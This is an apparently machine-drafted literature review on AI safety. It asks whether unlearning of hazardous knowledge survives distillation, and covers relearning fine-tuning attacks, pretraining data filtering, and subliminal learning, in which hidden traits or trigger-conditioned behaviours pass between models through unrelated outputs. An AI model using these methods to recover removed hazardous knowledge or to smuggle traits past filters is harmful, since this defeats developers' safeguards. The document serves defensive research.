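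*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adds noise to the groups of weights that are most sensitive to the forget set. It also limits training to the few layers that affect forgetting most and useful abilities least. The aim is to make unlearning survive quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory and can wipe out the small weight changes that unlearning makes. A method that withstands rounding is probably making deeper changes, but fine-tuning by an attacker is harder to withstand. Neither result shows whether targeted noise would reduce the compute UNDO needs.

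The toy model points to a difficulty in choosing which weights to noise. In the unlearned teacher at (0, 4.9), the stored knowledge is in b, but the slope on b is zero because a = 0 disconnects b from the output. A method that chose weights with large slopes would pick a, and adding noise to a would leave b at 4.9. Measuring the slopes in the original model, before unlearning, wouldn't fix this. At (1, 5), a small change to a affects the output five times as much as the same change to b, so the method would still pick a.

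To target UNDO's noise, a developer would therefore need to find stored knowledge that no longer affects the outputs. They could run a short relearning attack on the unlearned teacher and see which weights begin to matter as the knowledge returns. In the toy model, the slope on b becomes large as soon as a moves away from zero. The developer could then add noise to those weights in a fresh copy of the teacher, distil, and compare the student with one given the same amount of noise at random. The targeting would have worked if both students took equally long to repair but the first was much harder to attack.

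## Students that start from a pretrained base

Students that start from random weights or a heavily noised copy need a lot of training. To avoid this, developers usually start the student from pretrained weights. Those weights may contain hazardous knowledge, however thoroughly the developer removed it from the teacher.

### Why developers start from trained weights

A pretrained start helps most when the distillation run is short. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *KDFP*, used 100 million tokens to distill Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, into two kinds of student. One was Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model with its own pretraining, and the other was a version of the teacher with fewer layers. They tested the students on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene, so guessing scores 25%.

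| | Pretrained student | Layer-cut student |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 41.6% | 26.2% |
| After distillation | 41.3% to 41.7% | 25.9% |
| After ordinary training on the same text | 41.5% | 30.2% |

Distillation changed both students very little, so their starting weights determined nearly all of their scores. Students made by removing layers did better in earlier studies, but according to Swift and Psounis, those students went through a full pretraining run that repaired the damage from removing the layers.

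With more training, weights copied from a larger model do help. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned students with randomly initialized ones of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The pruned students consistently did better, but their advantage shrank as more of the original model was removed. The paper concludes that pruning transfers knowledge that extra tokens alone can't recover, which is useful for building a capable student but worrying if some of that knowledge is hazardous. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that analyse text instead of generating it. Students built from the teacher's layers did almost as well without distillation as with it, while randomly initialized students did much worse.

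Starting from pretrained weights can greatly reduce the training a student needs. In *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built small students by compressing the teacher's weights and trained them on 20 billion tokens. They report that these students match or beat models trained on trillions of tokens. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper about a compressed Polish model, the pruning method it follows needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data. By comparison, UNDO's most resistant students took 60% to 80% of the training steps of a full run.

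Some developers go further and start from a model that has already learned to follow instructions. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares this with starting from the pretrained base, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student that had already trained on the instruction data did better at most data sizes, but the gap almost closed when all 939,000 examples were used. The starting point therefore mattered less for skills that the training data taught thoroughly, but this doesn't apply to hazardous skills that the data never covers.

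The best-known released example of this practice comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released six smaller reasoning models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its large R1 model. If DeepSeek had first unlearned some hazardous topic in R1, the Qwen and Llama models would still have started with whatever they had learned about it in their own pretraining.

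### What four kinds of trained start already know

| Starting weights | Before distillation | What an unlearned teacher can change |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own base, from before unlearning | Has the knowledge and shows it | Whether the student shows it |
| A copied or pruned part of the unlearned teacher | May hold some of what unlearning suppressed | Whether repairing the student brings it back |
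| An unrelated base trained on unfiltered data | Probably has the knowledge and shows it | Whether the student shows it |
| A base trained on filtered data | Lacks the knowledge, as far as the filter worked | Whether the student learns it from traces in the teacher's outputs |

A student that starts from the teacher's own base model is the clearest case of one that begins with everything the developer wanted to remove. It is as large as the teacher, so it costs as much to run, but methods like DUET use such a student to remove knowledge from a model through distillation without damaging the model.

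An unrelated base can cause the same problem with less warning, because unlearning the teacher didn't change the weights the student starts from. The oracle-matching experiment showed that even a perfect teacher wouldn't help much.

Pruned students are harder to predict. A pruning method that scores parts of a model by their effect on its outputs might remove suppressed knowledge by accident. In the toy model's unlearned teacher, with weights of (0, 4.9), deleting the second weight wouldn't change the output, so the method would delete it. A developer who applied unlearning first and then measured effects on harmless text could remove some of the suppressed knowledge. But real pruning methods often remove whole layers or groups of units, and they would tend to keep any that both the hazardous knowledge and useful skills depend on.

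A low score straight after pruning is poor evidence of whether knowledge has been removed. A network with missing layers fails at almost everything, as Swift and Psounis' layer-cut student did before training, but its remaining layers may still hold a great deal of knowledge. The shrinking advantage in *Small LLMs* suggests that heavier pruning passes on less knowledge, so resistance to relearning might rise with the amount cut, much as it rose with α in UNDO. Relearning attacks on students pruned by different amounts could test this.

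### Whether the distillation text covers the hazardous domain

If a student already has the knowledge, the distillation text determines whether the student learns to suppress it. The loss changes the student only where its predictions on that text differ from the teacher's.

Because half of the text Lee and colleagues used for distillation was Korean, training suppressed their pretrained student's knowledge of Korean without removing it. If they had used only English, the student would probably have kept predicting Korean well. It already predicted English about as well as the oracle did, so the loss would have been small from the start and training would have changed little.

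A developer could therefore unlearn a teacher, distil it into an ordinary open base using text with the hazardous domain filtered out, and release a student that answers hazardous questions freely. Testers can easily find this failure by asking those questions. If the text does cover the domain, the student may pass the same test even though it has only suppressed the knowledge. Although filtering the distillation text helps a student that starts without the knowledge, it removes the examples that would have taught a student that already has the knowledge not to answer.

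The training text doesn't have to cover every fact. Zhong and colleagues trained DUET on 100 Harry Potter questions and tested it on 500. The overlap between the student's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0, so the effect extended well beyond the training questions.

The form of the teacher's signal also made a large difference. When Zhong and colleagues instead trained the model on written refusals to the Harry Potter questions, the overlap fell only to 37.8. On hazardous biology, DUET reduced another model's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while refusal training left it at 64.8%. Multiple-choice questions may not trigger a refusal learned in conversation. Even so, a developer who trains a student on sampled refusals shouldn't assume that it will withhold the same knowledge as the teacher in every format.

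### The missing direct test

The most informative test would use text covering the domain to distil an unlearned teacher into a large base that holds the knowledge, then run a relearning attack on the student. Nobody seems to have published such a test, apart from the small oracle-matching experiment, which used an oracle as the teacher rather than an unlearned model. Two studies come close, but neither reports a relearning attack on its distilled students.

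In one variation on DUET, Zhong and colleagues combined DUET's usual instructed teacher with two teachers that had gone through unlearning. The student again started with its knowledge of Harry Potter intact.

| | Harry Potter overlap, 500 questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 61.5% |
| Student of the instructed teacher alone | 4.9 | 61.5% |
| Student of all three teachers | 10.3 | 45.4% |
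| Student of all three, without the retain loss | 14.9 | 61.0% |

The unlearned teachers changed the student's behavior, and one of them also damaged its general knowledge. Zhong and colleagues attribute the damage partly to gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to predict the forget set badly. Their results don't show how quickly the student would recover its knowledge of Harry Potter under fine-tuning.

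Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, made a teacher without changing the large model's weights. They trained two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and used the difference between their logits to correct the large model's. If the large model gives a secret word a logit of 8, and the small models give it 6 with the forget set and 2 without, a correction of strength 1.5 lowers the large model's logit to 8 + 1.5 × (2 − 6) = 2. They then distilled the corrected predictions back into the original large model, using only the forget set as text.

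When Merchant and Levy sampled many answers to the same question, the distilled student leaked about as little as a model retrained without the forgotten data. They also found that the gradients of the distillation loss were largest in the middle layers, where earlier work suggests that models often store facts. They argue that distillation therefore does more than adjust the final layers.

The slopes don't reassure me about relearning. In the toy model, the largest slope was on a, yet the knowledge remained in b. Large slopes in the layers that store facts show that training changes those layers, but the facts may survive. Repeated sampling is a stricter test than asking once, but it still examines only the student's outputs.

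### Pretraining on filtered data

A pretrained base could still be a good starting point for a student if documents about the unwanted topic were filtered out of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents about sensitive biology from the data for some of them. They didn't use these models as students.

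The filter used a list of key terms that a large language model drew up from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter discarded everything flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

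O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the sensitive biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout. The team estimates that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of that subject. Further training might also undo the removal in a student that has only learned to copy its teacher's failure to answer, and developers usually train a student further after distillation.

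The pretrained student in the oracle-matching experiment may have relearned Korean quickly through stored knowledge or through general features. The filtered models had many general features from training on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, yet they still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge. General features are therefore a less likely explanation for fast relearning, at least for knowledge this specific.

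There are important limits to the result:

- **The questions were imperfect.** On the original biology benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model was trained only to about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used harder subsets that remove many such shortcuts.
- **The models could still use hazardous information they were given.** When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.
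- **The attack was affordable.** It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be the harder thing to get, since the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. A developer who wants to remove a tendency may therefore not get the same protection from a filtered base.

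### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A base model pretrained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge, but an attacker can still train it on that material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer can make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the material. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters.

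They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. They continued ordinary pretraining on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They kept separate records of recent gradients for the two kinds of training, so the medical steps interfered less with the ordinary ones.

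The test measured how many tokens of medical papers from the PubMed database each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
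| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Suppressing medicine throughout pretraining had a much larger effect than suppressing it afterward, which added little even to a filtered model. The advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest model. The models became slightly worse on general text and more so on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

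In the smallest models, they also tried distillation in place of gradient ascent. They trained the main model on medical text to match a tiny model that had learned only from filtered data. This is close to copying an oracle, but gradient ascent made the model harder to teach for the same loss of general ability.

Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression makes relearning slower than simple ignorance does. The toy model suggests one possibility. Two students start with almost no knowledge, one at (0.1, 0.1) and the other at (0.1, −0.08). Under gradient flow, the first takes 0.84 units of time to learn an output of 4.5. The second takes 1.30, because its second weight has the wrong sign and training first has to bring it back through zero.

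Glarou and Jaggi set a very different bar for recovery from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. In their largest model, filtering alone resisted only 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can get better at this by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style without learning many facts, and even an unfiltered model with a billion parameters isn't very good at it. When Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, their suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one even at the end of a longer attack.

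Suppression still added a delay of only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with a single random seed and didn't test genuinely hazardous knowledge or larger models. Their results are a reason to try suppression on a base that will become a student, but they don't show that the base's resistance would survive distillation.

### A filtered base with an unfiltered teacher

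The hardest case to judge is a student that starts without the hazardous knowledge and copies a teacher that has it, so that all of the risk comes from the distillation run. For example, a developer might have a small base model trained on filtered data and want to distill into it the most capable large model available, which was trained on unfiltered data.

If the distillation text includes the hazardous domain, the run could resemble a very long relearning attack. Hao and colleagues distilled on 20 billion tokens. If only 1.5% of the text in a run that size covered the hazardous domain, the student would train on 300 million tokens of it, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack. A filter that keeps the base clean during pretraining therefore has to apply to the distillation text too.

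Filtering that text removes the student's most direct source of the unwanted knowledge, but an unfiltered teacher can still leak it through predictions on harmless passages. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that what the teacher knows beyond the training data matters a lot. When the teacher had trained on the same instruction data as the student, distillation on the full dataset didn't help. The student averaged 51.5%, against 51.6% with ordinary training. When they used a teacher that had trained on much more data, the student's average rose by about four points on the same dataset. This shows that a student can acquire abilities from a teacher that it couldn't get from the data alone, but the tests covered general skills, so the gain doesn't measure how much unwanted knowledge would leak.

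Unlearning the teacher first should help, since a filtered base has no hidden copy of the knowledge that distillation could leave in place. Combining an unlearned teacher with a filtered base resembles Unlearn-and-Distill, except that the student already has extensive knowledge of ordinary biology. That knowledge might help the student learn more from faint traces in the teacher's outputs. But it might also allow a much shorter distillation run, which would give the traces less time to accumulate.

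Misleading answers from a teacher aren't a safe substitute for no answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on false biology documents to try to make them harder to attack, but the models often scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology and better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. If so, a filtered student trained on a teacher's confident nonsense could appear to regain knowledge without learning any hazardous facts.

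O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could test this case and the missing one together. They would unlearn a copy of the unfiltered model, use that copy and the original as teachers, and distil each into both kinds of base:

| Student's starting weights | Unlearned teacher | Original unfiltered teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Does silence learned by a large student survive a relearning attack? | Comparison: the student keeps its knowledge |
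| Filtered model | Does a pretrained student without the knowledge stay resistant? | How much does an unfiltered teacher pass on? |

All the students should train on the same text, once with biology documents included and once without. Each student should then undergo the same 305-million-token attack as the original models, as should a filtered model given the same amount of ordinary training on filtered text. The experimenters would also need to check whether the filtered and unfiltered models started from the same random weights, because a shared starting point might allow subliminal transfer that would not occur with an unrelated student.

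## Hidden signals between models that share starting weights

A developer can filter a secret out of the distillation text and lower the probabilities that point to it. Neither step would stop subliminal transfer, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through outputs with no visible connection to it. The first experiments found this effect almost exclusively between models that shared starting weights. If it always required shared starting weights, giving the student unrelated ones would be a complete defence. Two papers from 2026 dispute that requirement, so the defence may be only partial.

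### Owls, numbers and handwritten digits

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, were the first to describe the effect, and the journal *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a language model to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote long lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
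4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on those numbers.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. For comparison, the team also trained a student on numbers from the original model. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees. It appeared with a teacher that gave malicious answers too, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out reasoning also carried traits. The team read many examples and asked other language models to look for the traits, but neither method reliably found them.

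The transfer usually failed when the student came from a different base model than the teacher. Training on numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. The transfer also failed between most pairs of OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the team thinks OpenAI probably trained from the same saved weights.

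In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran a simpler version of the experiment 100 times, using handwritten digits and a small network. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the teacher's original random weights and learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise.

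The student never saw a digit or any of the teacher's digit outputs during training, but it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' earlier student recognised 3s without training on any, but it had the teacher's soft labels for other digits.

Two untrained models normally have identical weights if they share an architecture, an initialization method and a random seed, which is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random values. If their seeds are independent, their weights still come from the same range, but knowing one model's weights doesn't help predict the other's.

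### Why one step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and teacher that share starting weights θ₀. The derivation is short if the loss is the squared difference between their outputs. The teacher's weights later change by Δ, ending at θ₀ + Δ.

1. Let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at θ₀. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the original ones by about JΔ.
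2. The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's.
3. The loss is half the average of ‖JΔ‖², where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squares. A gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by η · E[JᵀJΔ], where E is the average over the distillation inputs and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
4. The inner product of this step with Δ measures how far the two point the same way. It is η · E[ΔᵀJᵀJΔ], which equals η · E‖JΔ‖².

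A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. The inner product is zero only if, to this level of approximation, that change leaves the outputs on every distillation input unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so it also holds for lists of numbers or random noise. Forward KL gives the same result for small changes, with a weighted sum of squares instead of a plain one.

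The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. Let K be the student's own table of slopes and g the gap between the two models' outputs. The inner product is then η · E[(KΔ)·g], which can be positive, negative or zero because KΔ and g need not point the same way.

A toy model with one hidden weight and two output weights illustrates this. The model multiplies the hidden weight by an owl weight to get its owl output, and by a number weight to get its number output. The teacher starts with a hidden weight of 1, an owl weight of 2 and a number weight of 3, so its outputs are 2 and 3. Owl training doubles the hidden weight, which raises the outputs to 4 and 6. Each student below changes only its hidden weight until its number output is 6.

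| Student's start | Hidden weight | Owl weight | Number weight | Owl output before | Owl output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Different hidden weight | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Different owl weight | 1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Different number weight | 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −4 |
| Both output weights different | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

When the student shares the teacher's starting weights, the inner product for the first step is 9η, as the theorem predicts. For the student whose number weight is −3, it is −27η, so training on numbers moves the hidden weight in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

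Two students whose starting weights differ from the teacher's still reach its owl output of 4, so the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between models with different starting weights. In this toy model, transfer depends on the ratio of the owl weight to the number weight, and two models can have the same ratio without sharing any weights.

### Many steps and large updates

The theorem covers one small step by the student and a small change in the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it applies only near the shared starting weights. According to the paper's analysis, a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over many steps.

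Kitkana and Arora measured what happens after the first step. At each point in training, they compared the direction that would improve the student's digit classification with the direction in which the meaningless outputs pushed the student. The two directions agreed only slightly, on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

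That slight agreement was enough to teach the student digits. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance. The student still matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A milder defence, which kept the student close to its original outputs early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, examine the same kind of experiment through the student's outputs instead of its weights. They ask how a step that improves the meaningless outputs, which they call ghost outputs, changes the digit outputs. If both models share a start and the teacher has taken one step, the change in the student's digit scores is a positive number times

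M Mᵀ · (−∇ℓ),

where −∇ℓ is the direction in which the teacher's own training pushed its digit scores. The matrix M describes how the ghost outputs and digit outputs are linked through the hidden layers. A matrix of the form M Mᵀ can shrink or bend a push but can't reverse it.

The number of ghost outputs limits how many independent directions M can carry, so three outputs transmit less than thirty do. After both models have taken many steps, their slopes no longer match exactly and the simple form no longer holds. Li and colleagues argue that an aligned part persists. They also report that transfer strictly required a shared initialization in their experiments.

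### Evidence for a shared start in language models

Animal preferences are a weak stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because a one-line instruction can produce them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills instead in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered ordinary instructions, and the team removed prompts and answers that mentioned spelling or counting letters. A student from the same base model trained on 11,000 of the answers and reached 59.8% accuracy.

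They repeated the test with a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron, and it learned nothing measurable:

| Student | Accuracy before | Trained on a control teacher's answers | Trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Qwen base | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Nemotron | 9.8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The Qwen row uses the original version of the experiment. The student that reached 59.8% came from a later version in which training changed only the attention layers of both models. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

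The same researchers also transferred a skill that the student lacked. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have seen in pretraining. A student with the same base model then trained on the teacher's unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's 32 highest next-token probabilities. When trained on sampled text, the student learned the answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

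Another experiment is closer to the case where a teacher hides something. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained only on number lists, which contained no names or French, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. So a student can acquire a behaviour that the teacher never displays in the distillation text. However, this teacher did display the behaviour when a prompt contained a woman's name, whereas an unlearned teacher is supposed to hide its knowledge whatever the prompt.

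*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failures of transfer between different base models. The team found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity. Training on the teacher's outputs makes the student add a similar vector. But different models represent the same concept with different internal directions, so a vector that helps predict one model's number lists may not help predict another's. When the team steered an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model with that trait.

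Blank and colleagues also reported that transfer failed when they trained all the student's weights instead of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions that leave the original weights fixed), or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser that rescales each update. If this held generally, hidden signals would matter less for a full distillation run, which usually updates every weight. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred preferences in a small language model with plain gradient descent on all its weights, at a much higher learning rate than usual.

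### Evidence that a shared start isn't necessary

Two models with the same starting weights begin with identical hidden layers and output layers, but the effect might depend on only one of these. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) separated the two in the digit experiment by redrawing the student's random weights one part at a time.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
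|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Less transfer, but it returned when there were enough meaningless outputs |
| Output weights for the meaningless outputs | Transfer mostly disappeared |
| Output weights for the digits | Accuracy stayed at chance, however many meaningless outputs there were |

Transfer also worked when the student's hidden layers had a different design from the teacher's, whether the student had one layer more or fewer or was a convolutional network, which scans an image in small patches. Brockers and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on compatible output layers. Similarly, in the toy model, the student with a different hidden weight still reached the teacher's owl output, but changing either output weight alone reversed the result.

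This finding conflicts with Li and colleagues' claim that a shared initialization is strictly necessary, but it is weaker evidence against relying on an independent random start than it first appears. The successful students still had the teacher's output weights. A new seed redraws those weights too, and Brockers and colleagues' theory predicts that transfer then fails completely. They also found that sharing all the starting weights isn't always sufficient. When they made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher's and student's output layers diverged during training and transfer collapsed.

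Language models use the same output layer for every token, so the same layer produces both the numbers and the word "owl". If two models start with unrelated output layers, training on similar text could make those layers compatible. Brockers and colleagues raised this possibility for models in the same family but didn't test it.

Tang and colleagues tested this much more directly. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and of the larger OLMo-1B. Some pairs of models shared their starting weights, and some shared their pretraining data or its order. The researchers trained each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. They then counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

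| Teacher and student | Pythia: beat every control | Pythia: median gain among those | OLMo: beat every control | OLMo: median gain among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same initialization, different data or order | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same data and order | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

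"Different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia and a different collection of text for OLMo. In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo in both directions. Transfer therefore does not require a shared initialization.

The same figures show how much shared starting weights can help. Among Pythia pairs with nothing in common, only 19% of students beat every control, and half of those gained less than a percentage point. The medians leave out the students that failed, so the typical gain across all runs would probably be even smaller. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

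In Pythia, model pairs that shared only their random starting weights transferred more than pairs that shared only their data order. In OLMo, pairs that shared only their data transferred slightly more than pairs that shared only their starting weights. Sharing starting weights seems to strengthen transfer in some model families and matter little in others.

These results fit better with *Beyond Owls* than they seem to. Dubiński and colleagues' test of a different base would probably have missed a small effect that appears in a minority of runs. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students, which let them detect such an effect.

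### Soft labels and traces of the animal

With soft labels, the advantage of a shared start largely disappeared. Tang and colleagues gave each student the opening of a web document, let it write a continuation, and trained it to match the teacher's full probabilities at every position. In all four kinds of pairing, students assigned more probability to the target animal than their controls did, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. In tests with larger models and other families, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

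Much of this transfer may be ordinary leakage of related content, since a teacher that likes bears can raise the probability of "bear" in text that never mentions one. If so, the result is weaker evidence against relying on an unrelated start than it looks, even though developers who own the teacher usually use soft labels. To test for leakage, the team trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss.

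Transfer then fell sharply. Some remained when the teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The signal hidden in unrelated tokens may therefore depend more on shared starting weights than the total signal does. This comparison involves very few models, and some tokens related to the animals may have stayed in the loss.

The signal in number lists can be fairly crude. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. Students built from the same model as the teacher still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The biased Pythia teacher evidently produced certain numbers more often, and the student learned to associate them with the animal. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-trained models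 found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so small models may rely on simpler signals.

### What a shared base would pass on

In all of these studies, the student picked up something that the teacher showed when prompted. None of them used a teacher that had been through unlearning, so applying their results to knowledge removal is an inference.

If a student starts from the teacher's base weights from before unlearning, Δ in the theorem is the change that unlearning made, and the student's first distillation step can't point away from it. If that change only suppressed the knowledge, the student moves towards the same suppression. In the earlier two-weight model, a student at (1, 5) would follow its teacher to about (0, 4.9).

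Normally, a student that holds the hazardous knowledge goes on showing it if the distillation text leaves out that topic. A student that starts from the teacher's base might stop showing it anyway, because unlearning also slightly changes the teacher's predictions for harmless text, and those changes carry the hidden signal. Someone who tested the student with questions could then conclude that the knowledge had been removed, although the training text never covered the topic.

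The pull is probably weak for a well-made teacher. Its strength is E‖JΔ‖², which measures how much unlearning changed the teacher's outputs on the distillation text. A retain loss should keep this small on harmless text, but predictions can shift without changing the average loss. Kitkana and Arora's student also learned digits even though the alignment was very slight.

It is also unclear whether silence about a topic would transfer in the same way as a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that preference studies use teachers that favour the trait, such as a model that loves owls, so they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the preference from one that has only become more likely to mention owls. An unlearned teacher disfavours the topic it has forgotten. If students mostly acquire the concept rather than the teacher's attitude towards it, a hidden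 signal from unlearning could make the hazardous topic more prominent in the student.

An unrelated base has no such guaranteed pull in either direction. Starting the student from one avoids most of the hidden signal, at least when the student trains on sampled text, but it doesn't remove knowledge the base already has.

### What a shared random seed would pass on

A student that begins from the teacher's own random seed starts with no knowledge, but its Δ is far larger because it covers all of the teacher's training, including pretraining on the hazardous material and the later unlearning. The digit experiments show that such a student can acquire a skill from seemingly unrelated outputs. In the worst case, training would pull the student towards all of the teacher's weights, including those that store suppressed knowledge.

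The theorem can't establish this, because it applies only to small changes and pretraining is an enormous one. The two-weight model shows how the theorem's conclusion can fail after a large change. Suppose the teacher began at (0.1, 0.1), learned the hazardous skill and ended at (0, 4.9) after unlearning. The straight-line approximation predicts a teacher output of about 0.48, but the real output is 0. A student at (0.1, 0.1) that copies this output makes both weights slightly smaller, so its second weight moves away from the teacher's 4.9 even though they share a start.

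In that example, the stored 4.9 has no effect on the teacher's outputs, so it can't influence the student. In a large network, though, weights that support Korean may also support English, and the student has to match the teacher's English. If sharing the teacher's starting weights leads the student to rebuild the same English mechanisms in the same place, it might also gain some of what Korean would need. A student with an independent seed would have to build its own mechanisms for English, which might be less useful for Korean.

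Tang and colleagues' work on unfinished models is relevant to how sensitive a random start is. They used Pythia models saved at different stages of pretraining as teachers and students, with soft labels. Students from step 2,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run acquired almost nothing from late teachers, although those teachers had strong preferences. Teachers from step 2,000 did pass their weaker preferences to late students. The ability to acquire a preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps, after the ability to transmit one.

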